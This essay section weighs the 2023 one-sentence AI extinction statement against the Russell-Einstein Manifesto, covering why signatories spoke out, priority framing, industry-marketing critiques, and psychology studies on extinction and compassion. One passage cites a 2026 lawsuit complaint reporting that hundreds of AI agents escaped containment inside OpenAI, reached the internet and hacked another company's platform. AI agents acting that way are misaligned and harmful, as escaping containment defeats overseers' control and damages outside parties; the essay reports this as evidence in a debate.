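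Krueger and Hendrycks both wanted the statement to succeed, so their word alone is not strong evidence that the silence was widespread. But an anonymous 2022 survey supports their account. The research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and nearly half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Only about one in six of the people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the respondents who gave that estimate still numbered far more than a handful.

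### What a public list of names changes

The survey had been public for nine months when the statement appeared, so anyone could already have learned that many researchers were worried. A list of names also creates common knowledge of that worry, which the Center for AI Safety gave as one of its aims.

A young researcher without a permanent job might think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone but say nothing, because she expects her colleagues to think she is a crank. Some of those colleagues may also be worried and keep quiet for the same reason. Each of them takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't concerned, and so continues to say nothing.

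If she reads the survey, she learns that many researchers share her worry, but not which ones. She can't tell whether the professor who will judge her next job application has read it. Even if he has, and privately agrees with her, he may not want to defend her in front of a committee he expects to laugh. She needs to know what he believes about the other committee members, and she can't learn that from an anonymous survey.

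Suppose a student who worries about AI extinction sees in the newspapers that Hinton and Bengio top the list of people who signed the 2023 statement. She knows that her professor has seen the list too, and he knows that the committee has. Anyone who calls the worry ridiculous is now also calling two Turing Award winners ridiculous, in front of people who know it. The student may still keep quiet, but speaking has become less risky for her, and if she does speak, she makes it less risky for someone more timid.

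The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled chains of this kind in 1978. Suppose that in a group of ten researchers, one will speak regardless of what the others do, another once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the person waiting for just one other drops out, only the first researcher speaks, even though the group's opinions have hardly changed. So it matters a great deal who goes early. Hinton was a good choice because he had the highest standing in the field and no longer had an employer that his statements could embarrass. The Center also released more than 350 names together, so most signatories didn't have to be the second or the tenth to speak.

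The common knowledge this creates is fairly weak, though. A reader learns that the signatories accept one sentence, which gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. The list of signatories also can't show what share of the field agrees, because researchers who thought the risk negligible had nothing to sign. And a signature can mean less than it seems to. Two days after the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, wrote that he should learn not to join group statements (Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*).

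There is also some evidence that people in AI kept part of their worry private after the 2023 statement. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that many executives and senior researchers in AI "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Two senior Anthropic researchers quickly backed him in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, whereas the 2023 statement gave no probability. This looks like Granovetter's chain on a small scale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post and described an online panic among people who had never heard that AI researchers estimate such odds. Three years after the statement, researchers'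 worry was apparently still news to much of the public.

### Why the text is so short

Hendrycks told Roose that the organizers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, he gave Meyer (2023) the more practical reason that people "might object to small details".

Small objections to individual measures can add up to a large loss of signatures. Suppose 1,000 researchers agree that AI might cause extinction, and 95% of them accept each of 30 proposed measures. If their objections are independent, the share who accept all 30 is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A text with all the measures would then get about 215 signatures instead of a possible 1,000. In reality, people who dislike one measure tend to dislike others too, so the loss would be smaller. But the least popular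 measure still limits the total. If only 300 of the researchers would accept a pause, at most 300 of them would sign a letter that calls for one.

This is roughly what happened with the Future of Life Institute's letter in March. According to O'Brien, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected its call for a voluntary pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". As Meyer pointed out, the 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced, but it no longer calls for a pause.

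The shorter text did not attract more signatories than the March letter, partly because anyone could sign the letter, while the Center published only names it considered prominent enough. But leaving out remedies led the company heads to sign.

Proposing no remedy also saved the organizers of the 2023 statement a lot of negotiation. Russell had to negotiate with Joliot-Curie over the Manifesto, which ended up with footnotes from two signatories. The 2023 statement needed no footnotes, but signing it commits people to very little. Hendrycks accepted this and told one of Meyer's colleagues he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies". He was counting on people finding it easier to discuss what to do once they had acknowledged the danger together.

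Krueger seems to think the bet only partly succeeded. He told Mattila in a 2026 interview, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had hoped for "more of a reaction from governments". By then he was making far more specific demands.

### Where the idea of ranking dangers comes from

The statement's use of the word "priority" fits an older philosophical argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit himself believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might go on for a very long time.

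Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this into a research field. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His best-known paper on the subject, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, appeared in 2013, so researchers in the field were using the statement's key phrase, "global priority", ten years before the statement.

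The method for comparing dangers comes mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its researchers ask three things about a problem:

- Scale: how much good would it do to solve a given share of the problem?
- Tractability: if people put in 1% more resources, what share of the problem would that solve?
- Neglectedness: by what percentage would one extra dollar increase the resources already going into it?

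Multiplying the answers gives how much good an extra dollar does. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars adds 1% to a field that spends $100 million a year but only 0.001% to one that spends $100 billion.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who later signed the 2023 statement, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, counting unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. He put it at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These were one person's judgments, made before ChatGPT, and Ord warned that each could easily be off by a factor of three. Still, someone who believed these figures had grounds for saying that AI was about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's future. The statement's word "alongside" is a very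 mild way to put that, but a blunter sentence would have lost many of the signatories.

### A worked ranking

Whether extinction ranks above other dangers can depend on who gets counted. Suppose an official has to compare two dangers. Danger A has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people, and Danger B has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths.

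| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss if 100 billion future people count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger A | 10% | 100 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Danger B | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 108 million |

If only people alive today count, A ranks higher. But extinction would also prevent everyone who would have been born later from existing, while after A the survivors could carry on. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 billion of these future people and their lives count equally. Then B costs 0.1% of 108 billion, or 108 million, and ranks far above A. (The table treats A as costing no future lives, which is a simplification, since some of its victims would have had children.)

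Far fewer than 100 billion future people would change the order. The two dangers tie at 2 billion, which is about 15 years of births at the current rate. They also tie if we count no future people but the chance of B is 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and no one can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely.

The order can change again if the official asks where to spend the next million dollars. Suppose the world already spends $10 billion a year on A and $100 million on B, and that a 1% increase in spending on either removes the same fraction of that danger. The extra million then does about 80 times as much good spent on B as on A, even counting only people alive today. But if people know so little about how to reduce B that 1% more spending removes only a hundredth as much of it, the million does slightly more good spent on A.

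The 2023 statement doesn't indicate which of these calculations its signatories had in mind. A signatory who cares about distant generations could sign because of the 108 million. Another could count only living people, rank extinction from AI a little below a bad pandemic, and still agree that it is "a" priority alongside pandemics. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate doesn't need to count future people either, because a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, eighty times as many as A. Signatories also didn't have to accept that multiplying probabilities by stakes is the right method. Many people distrust it for tiny probabilities, because a far-fetched scenario can outrank any ordinary problem if the stakes are large enough.

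This seems like a strength in a statement meant to bring people together, but it would be a problem for anyone setting a budget, because the calculations lead to very different amounts.

### What priority framing does well

The main strength of priority framing is that people can accept it and keep their loyalties. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes professors from Chinese universities, the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and an American congressman. When they signed, Russia was at war with Ukraine, and China claimed Taiwan as its territory. They did not have to comment on these conflicts or set aside their feelings about them. Even a nationalist who cares only about his own country can rank preventing extinction as a high priority, because his country would not survive it.

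Russell tried hard to get a Soviet and a Chinese scientist to sign, but got neither. The comparison is a bit unfair to him, since the Manifesto called for distasteful limits on national sovereignty, and the 2023 signatories endorsed nothing as likely to antagonize a government. But the weaker request clearly worked better for getting signatories from rival countries.

People committed to other causes could also sign. Meyer asked McKibben whether the statement might draw attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and was always hopeful that people might deal with one of these challenges "in timely fashion".

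Framing AI extinction as a priority also suits the way governments work. An official can't do much with the Manifesto's instruction to remember her humanity, but governments rank dangers all the time. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, scores each danger by likelihood and impact so that departments can plan for it. An official who accepts the 2023 statement can add an entry for AI, put someone in charge of it, and ask for money. The statement doesn't give a likelihood, so she would have to find one elsewhere. But she can start small and expand the work later, without waiting for war to be abolished.

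The statement compares AI to two dangers that already have international institutions. The World Health Organization coordinates responses to pandemics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Readers can infer that AI should have a similar institution, though the statement doesn't propose one. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international body like the atomic agency a week earlier. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. He cited pandemics, which "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", as a reason to start early.

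The press release also compared the signatories to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist whose laboratory built the first atomic bombs. It quoted his line "We knew the world would not be the same" and noted that he later called for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. Oppenheimer was recalling the first bomb test, in July 1945, when the bomb had already been built. Hendrycks wanted the discussion about AI to happen at an earlier stage. He called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb", and told O'Brien that the signatories were like scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had a bomb.

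An early warning about a powerful technology can persuade a government to develop it before its rivals do. In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The letter urged the government to speed up research, and it helped start the American atomic bomb project. In the magazine Undark, Ryan Calo, an American law professor who specializes in AI, made a similar point about the 2023 statement. He thought talk of existential risk might lead US policymakers to decide not to let China win.

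### A warning from the people selling the product

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were warning about something their own companies were building as fast as they could, which many readers found suspicious. When the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled Brian Merchant's March 2023 argument that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". A product that might be powerful enough to end the world is presumably also powerful enough to be useful to businesses. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

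Calo's article has the fullest version of the objection. He believed most signatories were sincere, but thought a fixation on extinction would suit the industry whatever they intended. Fixing biased systems or compensating for lost jobs costs a company real money, while he predicted that action against extinction would amount to "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Meyer noticed that the statement made AI sound powerful "while avoiding any concrete actions" that could limit the companies' options later.

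The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a different motive, the desire to influence regulation. He speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for more regulation, and noted that the Center's funding was opaque. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then got a say in writing the laws. Altman had said he supported government licenses for makers of the largest models, and a big company can afford a license more easily than a small rival can.

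Critics still make both charges. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats insiders' warnings as a demand for unprecedented investment, and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that talk of extinction can advertise the technology's power. When Hubinger backed Coxon in September 2026, some people saw it as fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios.

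The usual answer, that a warning can be true whatever the motives of the person giving it, is correct, but it helps the 2023 statement less than it would help the Manifesto. Russell gave reasons, so a reader who distrusted him could still check the effects of fallout. The 2023 statement gives no argument, so its signatories' reputations are the only evidence it offers, and a motive to exaggerate weakens that evidence.

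A better reply is that many of the signatories did not work for AI companies. The idea for the statement came from an academic, Hinton had just left his job at Google, and many of the other scientists worked at universities. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. If the companies had invented the worry to sell software, it's hard to see why so many researchers with nothing to sell would share it. Researchers do gain from making their subject sound important, as Calo observed, but that is true in every field.

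Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. In February 2015, for example, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is decent evidence that he was sincere, but he may also have benefited from the idea, since OpenAI recruited people by promising to build AI safely.

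That quotation now appears in a lawsuit. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that "Defendants must be stopped" and quotes years of warnings from the companies and their leaders in support. So by 2026 an AI company's talk of extinction could be used against it in court. This is weak evidence about 2023, when executives could sign a sentence that demanded nothing of them and not expect to end up in court over it.

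The complaint also bears on Calo's view that the danger was far-fetched. He wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from the models of the day to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. This falls far short of extinction, but containment has failed in practice, which makes it harder to treat the warning as mere marketing.

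Critics have a stronger argument when they say that priorities compete. According to Fung, Hendrycks replied on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, so it's "not ‘either/or’ but ‘yes/and’". Calo agreed that this was possible in theory, but pointed out that money and attention are finite and that the signatories had themselves chosen the word "priority". He is right about the word, because an official who moves AI extinction up her list has to move something else down unless she gets a bigger budget.

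The objection about regulation is also harder to answer than the one about marketing, because a sincere executive can still prefer rules that favor his own company. Meta's leaders didn't sign, which is odd if the warning was good publicity, but Meta was giving its models away for others to use and modify, and strict licensing would have threatened that. The companies' choices about signing therefore fit their commercial interests fairly well, and they also fit what LeCun and Hinton had each been saying about the danger. So an executive's signature probably shouldn't sway a reader much either way, and the academics' signatures should count for more.

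## Whether people respond to a danger to the whole species

The Manifesto's signatories doubted that their appeal would reach readers, because "mankind" feels "vague and abstract" and readers might picture only "a dimly apprehended humanity". Russell and Einstein tried to overcome this in two ways. They asked readers to judge as members of one species, and they told readers that the danger was to their own children and grandchildren. These appeals are in tension, because a reader who fears for her grandchildren may not be thinking about anybody else's, and the species' point of view requires her to care about people she will never meet.

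Psychologists have since run experiments on both ideas, mostly without the Manifesto in mind. A person who reads a warning may feel more concern, want a different policy, or give something up, and evidence of one of these effects is little help in predicting the others. Russell needed all three to some degree. His readers had to care, want their governments to renounce war, and accept the limits on national sovereignty that this would require.

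### How bad people think extinction is

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people see a greater difference between peace and a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

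Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dying as second, and extinction as worst. These participants then said which gap was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second gap. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first, because with 8 billion people alive it represents 6.4 billion deaths and the second represents 1.6 billion. So someone who chooses the second probably cares about something else that extinction would destroy, such as the future.

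Other participants read versions in which the researchers changed the victims, the type of harm or what came afterwards. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
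| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and very good future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. The results might have supported him more strongly if the researchers had kept his figure of 99% killed, because that leaves only 80 million more people to die in an extinction and makes recovery harder to imagine.

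People were nearly twice as likely to see the end of a species as special when the species was zebras rather than humans. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel less for individual zebras, so they pay less attention to the immediate harm. A scenario involving sterilization seems to have worked similarly in the British sample, but in the American sample the effect was too small to rule out chance.

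The Manifesto contains both kinds of material. Its signatories described radiation as a "slow torture", drawing attention to the people dying. They also offered "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" if people could forget their quarrels, which resembles the version that had the largest effect. But Schubert and colleagues simply told participants that the future would have no wars, crime or depression, while Russell had to persuade his readers of the future he described.

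How much worse people consider extinction than a catastrophe with survivors probably matters less for the Manifesto than for the 2023 statement. Someone who thinks extinction is only a little worse than the death of 80% of humanity still has an excellent reason to prevent a nuclear war, which could cause either. The difference matters more to an official who applies the 2023 statement's priority framing and ranks extinction against likelier catastrophes that would leave survivors.

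Schubert and colleagues also gave the plain version to people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgment may be a key reason people take up the cause. But they recruited participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and similar groups, where many people have presumably come across Parfit's argument, so participants may have learned the judgment through their involvement in the cause.

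### Whether concern changes priorities

Most people agree that extinction would be bad. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called it bad, and participants rated how strongly humanity needs to prevent it at 6 out of 7 on average. But people can say this without giving anything up. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also asked people to weigh preventing extinction against other things they want.

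Survey answers depended heavily on the question. In July 2022, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent said 11% of the world's income should go to it, roughly the share the world spends on health care. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in March 2024, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

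Individual answers varied widely around that average. The standard deviation of the ranks people gave extinction was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had picked a rank at random. For the spread to be that wide, many people must have put extinction near the top of the list and many others near the bottom.

Participants thought extinction was possible, but they wanted the chance to be much higher before they would rank it first. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% among Americans and 15% among 143 people in China. The median threshold for ranking it first was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

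Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in two experiments. In January 2023 they asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely a threat to a city of one million people would have to be before it became the top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for extinction than the other half did, with a median of 9.5% rather than 20%. But when they compared extinction directly with health care, education and three other issues, they gave it hardly any more weight than the other half did.

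In March 2023 the researchers studied another 568 Americans and gave some of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes. The training didn't lead people to give extinction a higher priority either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. These results suggest that the arithmetic behind priority framing may not win the public over.

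Coleman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Both experiments used a scale from −3 to +3, on which positive numbers favor work on extinction over the other issues. The control group averaged +0.54 in January and −0.68 in March. The January group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while the March group had started by estimating how likely extinction was. This may not be the reason for the difference, but people's priorities seem able to shift quite a bit, even though these two lessons failed to shift them.

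### Feeling part of humanity

Coleman and colleagues asked about a danger to the species, but they didn't ask anyone to think as a member of it. Some people seem to think that way without being asked. The psychologist Sam McFarland and colleagues became interested in such people after reading reports about those who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust. According to *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity*, they wanted to find out why some people identify with the "human family" more than others do, and with what consequences.

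McFarland's Identification With All Humanity scale has nine questions. One asks how close people feel to their community, to Americans and to "people all over the world". Another, which *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* quotes, asks how often they use the word "we" for each group. Some people feel close to everybody, so researchers often adjust the humanity score for the scores on the other two groups. The adjusted score reflects how much closer someone feels to humanity than their answers about the other groups would predict.

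High scorers tend to have more empathic concern for others, with a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also tend to be less prejudiced, with correlations usually between −0.3 and −0.6. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that they are more inclined to think they should help everyone impartially (0.33) and slightly less willing to harm some people for the greater good (−0.19). *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* links the trait to experience with AI. So some people come close to the point of view Russell wanted, but these correlations don't show whether a text can bring others to it.

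Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested whether people who identify with the world will also give money to benefit it. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) describes the game the participants played. Each player got 10 tokens, worth about 50 cents each, and could keep them or put them in a local or world account. The researchers tripled the money in the world account and divided it equally among 12 people, four from each of three countries.

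A player who put one token in the world account got only a quarter of a token back, while the other 11 players gained a quarter each. Each player ended with 10 tokens if all 12 kept theirs, and with 30 if all 12 put everything in the world account. Disarmament has a somewhat similar structure, since both sides would be better off if both disarmed, but each is tempted to keep its own weapons.

Grimalda and colleagues used three questions of their own to measure how much people identified with the world, and found that those who identified with it more gave more to the world account. These people also gave more in the local and national games, so they weren't helping strangers at their neighbors' expense. In *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, Buchan, Jeong and Ward (2017) found that strong identification with a local group in South Korea and the United States can extend to the whole world. If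 that is right, people may not have to give up their local loyalties to follow the first half of the Manifesto's most famous line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest."

Other results from this research are less encouraging for Russell. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018), in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, report that people felt significantly less attached to the world than to their country or their local community. People who identified strongly with the world also overestimated how much others would give to the world account. Russell's argument requires both sides to change how they judge, and people who expect too much of the other side may give up when they are disappointed. The sacrifice was also much smaller than giving up national sovereignty, since a player who gave everything to the world lost at most $3.75.

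All of this evidence comes from comparing people who already differ. Sparkman and colleagues came closer to testing the Manifesto's appeal in an experiment summarized in *Global human identification*. They tried to make Americans identify more with all humanity and partly succeeded. Participants felt a stronger bond with humanity but no more concern for it, and they had no stronger intention to help slow the spread of COVID-19.

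This is a fairly direct test, since the pandemic threatened people everywhere. It also shows the risk of reading too much into correlations. In the same collection of research, Barragan and Meltzoff found that Americans who identified more with humanity were more motivated to wear masks. Identification was therefore associated with helpful behavior, but a stronger feeling of being bonded with humanity didn't produce it. Empathy may cause both the identification and the behavior, or concern for humanity may cause the behavior and be much harder to increase than the feeling of a bond.

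Sharing a danger doesn't seem to make people identify with humanity automatically either. Wlodarczyk and colleagues surveyed people in Spain and Chile twice during strict lockdowns, two months apart, and found that identification with humanity fell between the surveys. Participants' concerns apparently became more local, even though the danger was worldwide.

Psychologists call an identity wide enough to include rival groups a superordinate identity. Emphasizing it can make people less likely to deny others' humanity. However, *At the roots of attribution of human rights to migrants* describes a minority of studies in which people who saw others as sharing their humanity became more willing to defend harm done to those others. In one, a benevolent picture of humanity helped perpetrators justify their actions without improving their opinion of the victims.

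The Manifesto mentions Hiroshima and the Bikini test without naming the country responsible for either. This omission helped it keep its promise not to favor one group, but it also meant that an American could identify with the human species without thinking about what the United States had done to other people.

Incentives may matter more than identity. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) divided people into groups of six, each made up of two local groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a coin or invest it in a project that paid out if enough of them invested. They invested in the six-person project 68% of the time when it was the only option, but 45% of the time when they could also invest in an equally rewarding local project, although they didn't keep significantly more coins. When the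 six-person project's payoff was raised by a quarter, investment in it rose back to 61%.

The groups in this experiment were invented and played for pennies, so it bears on the Manifesto only indirectly. But it suggests that people willing to cooperate will often do so with the group nearest to them unless the larger project pays better. Russell gave nations a reason of this kind to cooperate when he said that none of them could gain anything from a nuclear war. This argument from self-interest may have been more useful than his appeal to think as a species.

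### Compassion for one and for many

The Manifesto's turn to children and grandchildren relies on people feeling more for a few than for many, a tendency the American psychologist Paul Slovic has studied for decades. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people saw less benefit in saving a fixed number of lives when more lives were at risk overall. They called this psychophysical numbing.

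In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) concluded that sympathy could begin to weaken with the second victim. Swedish students read about a poor girl called Rokia, a boy called Moussa, or both. On average, they said they would give about 38 kronor to one child but only 26 to the two together. When 168 other students could give away money they had just earned, the gap was much smaller, at 24.5 kronor against 21.5. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, so the evidence from real donations is weaker.

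The same researchers found a way to undo the effect. Students offered 20 kronor to eight unrelated children but 32 to eight children from one family, about as much as they offered to a single child. This gives some support to appeals to the human family. But the experiment had only 131 participants, spread over five versions, and the gifts were hypothetical. A family of eight in one photograph is also much easier to picture than 8 billion people.

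One case outside the laboratory is Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold after newspapers printed photographs of his body. Aikichi Kuboyama, the Lucky Dragon crewman who died, was a possible equivalent for the Manifesto, but its signatories gave the fishermen only one sentence and named none of them.

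Later research has been less kind to the theory:

- *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants. People helped less when there were more victims, but the number of victims had no significant effect on empathic concern.
- Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying the victims changed how people felt but not how much they gave.
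- *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many in emotion, helping or support for policies.
- FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three failed attempts to repeat the first of the 1997 studies. They found the opposite effect.
- FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records that Maier and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment on identifiable victims and found no effect at all.

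Numbers probably do numb people in some situations, but the effect seems small and unreliable, so it would be a mistake to blame it for most of the public's indifference to extinction. The results are also mixed on whether people who feel more help more, so a warning that moves people may not be effective.

The situation matters too. Meier found in *Compassion for all* that appeals on GoFundMe raised more money when the group of victims seemed larger, perhaps because visitors to the fundraising site can compare several appeals side by side. According to the Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion*, Lim and DeSteno found that compassion stopped fading when they convinced people that their help would make a difference. The need for that belief could be a serious obstacle for warnings about extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked how much various actors could do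 to reduce the risk, participants rated governments at 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens at only 3.0.

Compassion research is indirect evidence about how people respond to the risk of extinction, because the students who read about Rokia weren't going to go hungry themselves, whereas anyone who reads about human extinction is a potential victim.

### Support for using the bomb

If people took the species' point of view by default, few would want to drop a nuclear bomb on a city to save their own soldiers. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a situation modeled on Truman's in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has attacked the United States, and a ground war would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. The United States would win either way, but the president could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on Iranian civilians.

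Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60% supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). A majority put American troops and war aims first even when the bomb would kill millions. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering using nuclear weapons in a war, according to *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

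Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, reran the scenario in the fall of 2024 with 2,957 American adults and varied the numbers. When the article didn't mention American deaths, 14% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50% when 40,000 soldiers were at stake. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 15% to 36%. More than 20% preferred to use the bomb even to save 100 soldiers.

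These figures are lower than those from 2017, but the two teams drew their samples differently, so it's unclear whether Americans have changed their minds. At least half the respondents preferred the ground war in every version, which suggests that many people do give foreign lives considerable weight.

Until American losses reached 8,000, it made little difference to respondents whether the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. Slovic and colleagues see this as psychic numbing, in which large numbers stop registering emotionally. A simpler explanation for some respondents is that they gave Iranian lives almost no weight. Someone who would kill 2 million people to save 100 soldiers may be indifferent to the death toll rather than numb to it. Others did distinguish between the two death tolls once more soldiers were at risk. One respondent wrote that killing 2 million people to protect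 40,000 was unacceptable, but that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok".

Attitudes unrelated to Iran also predicted the answers. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight issues, including the death penalty, abortion and whether some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who took the punitive side on five or more were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who took it on one or none. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats, but the gap was much smaller between people who were equally punitive. This fits Russell's view that people judge war as partisans, although their partisanship seems to reflect punitive attitudes more than party.

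These respondents might not have rejected the Manifesto. The scenario leaves out Russell's first premise, that nobody can win, because only the United States uses a nuclear weapon and it faces no threat of extinction. This is closer to the world of 1947, when Russell himself was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Slovic and colleagues also varied the death tolls but did not test a humanitarian message. A closer test would let the other side strike back, and would show half the respondents the Manifesto's appeal before they chose.

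The experiment does show a risk in asking people to think of those they love. Women were more likely than men to support a strike in all ten surveys that gave a number of American deaths to avoid, and less likely in the two that gave no number. Slovic and colleagues think the women were more concerned with protecting the troops. On that reading, concern for people close to home made respondents readier to use the bomb. The Manifesto's signatories wanted the same kind of concern to turn readers against war, which could work only if readers believed that fallout would reach their own grandchildren as well as the enemy's.

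## What readers take from a list of dangers

The Manifesto states outright that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Readers of the 2023 statement have to judge the size of the danger partly from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and they can come away with very different ideas of what the signatories believe, as even one of the signatories did.

### What Schneier thought he had signed

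The press coverage surprised Schneier, the security expert who regretted signing. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He thought the risk from AI was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the statement to mean the same. He put the three dangers "in the same bucket" and reasoned that the world could surely devote as much effort to AI as to future pandemics. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparison.

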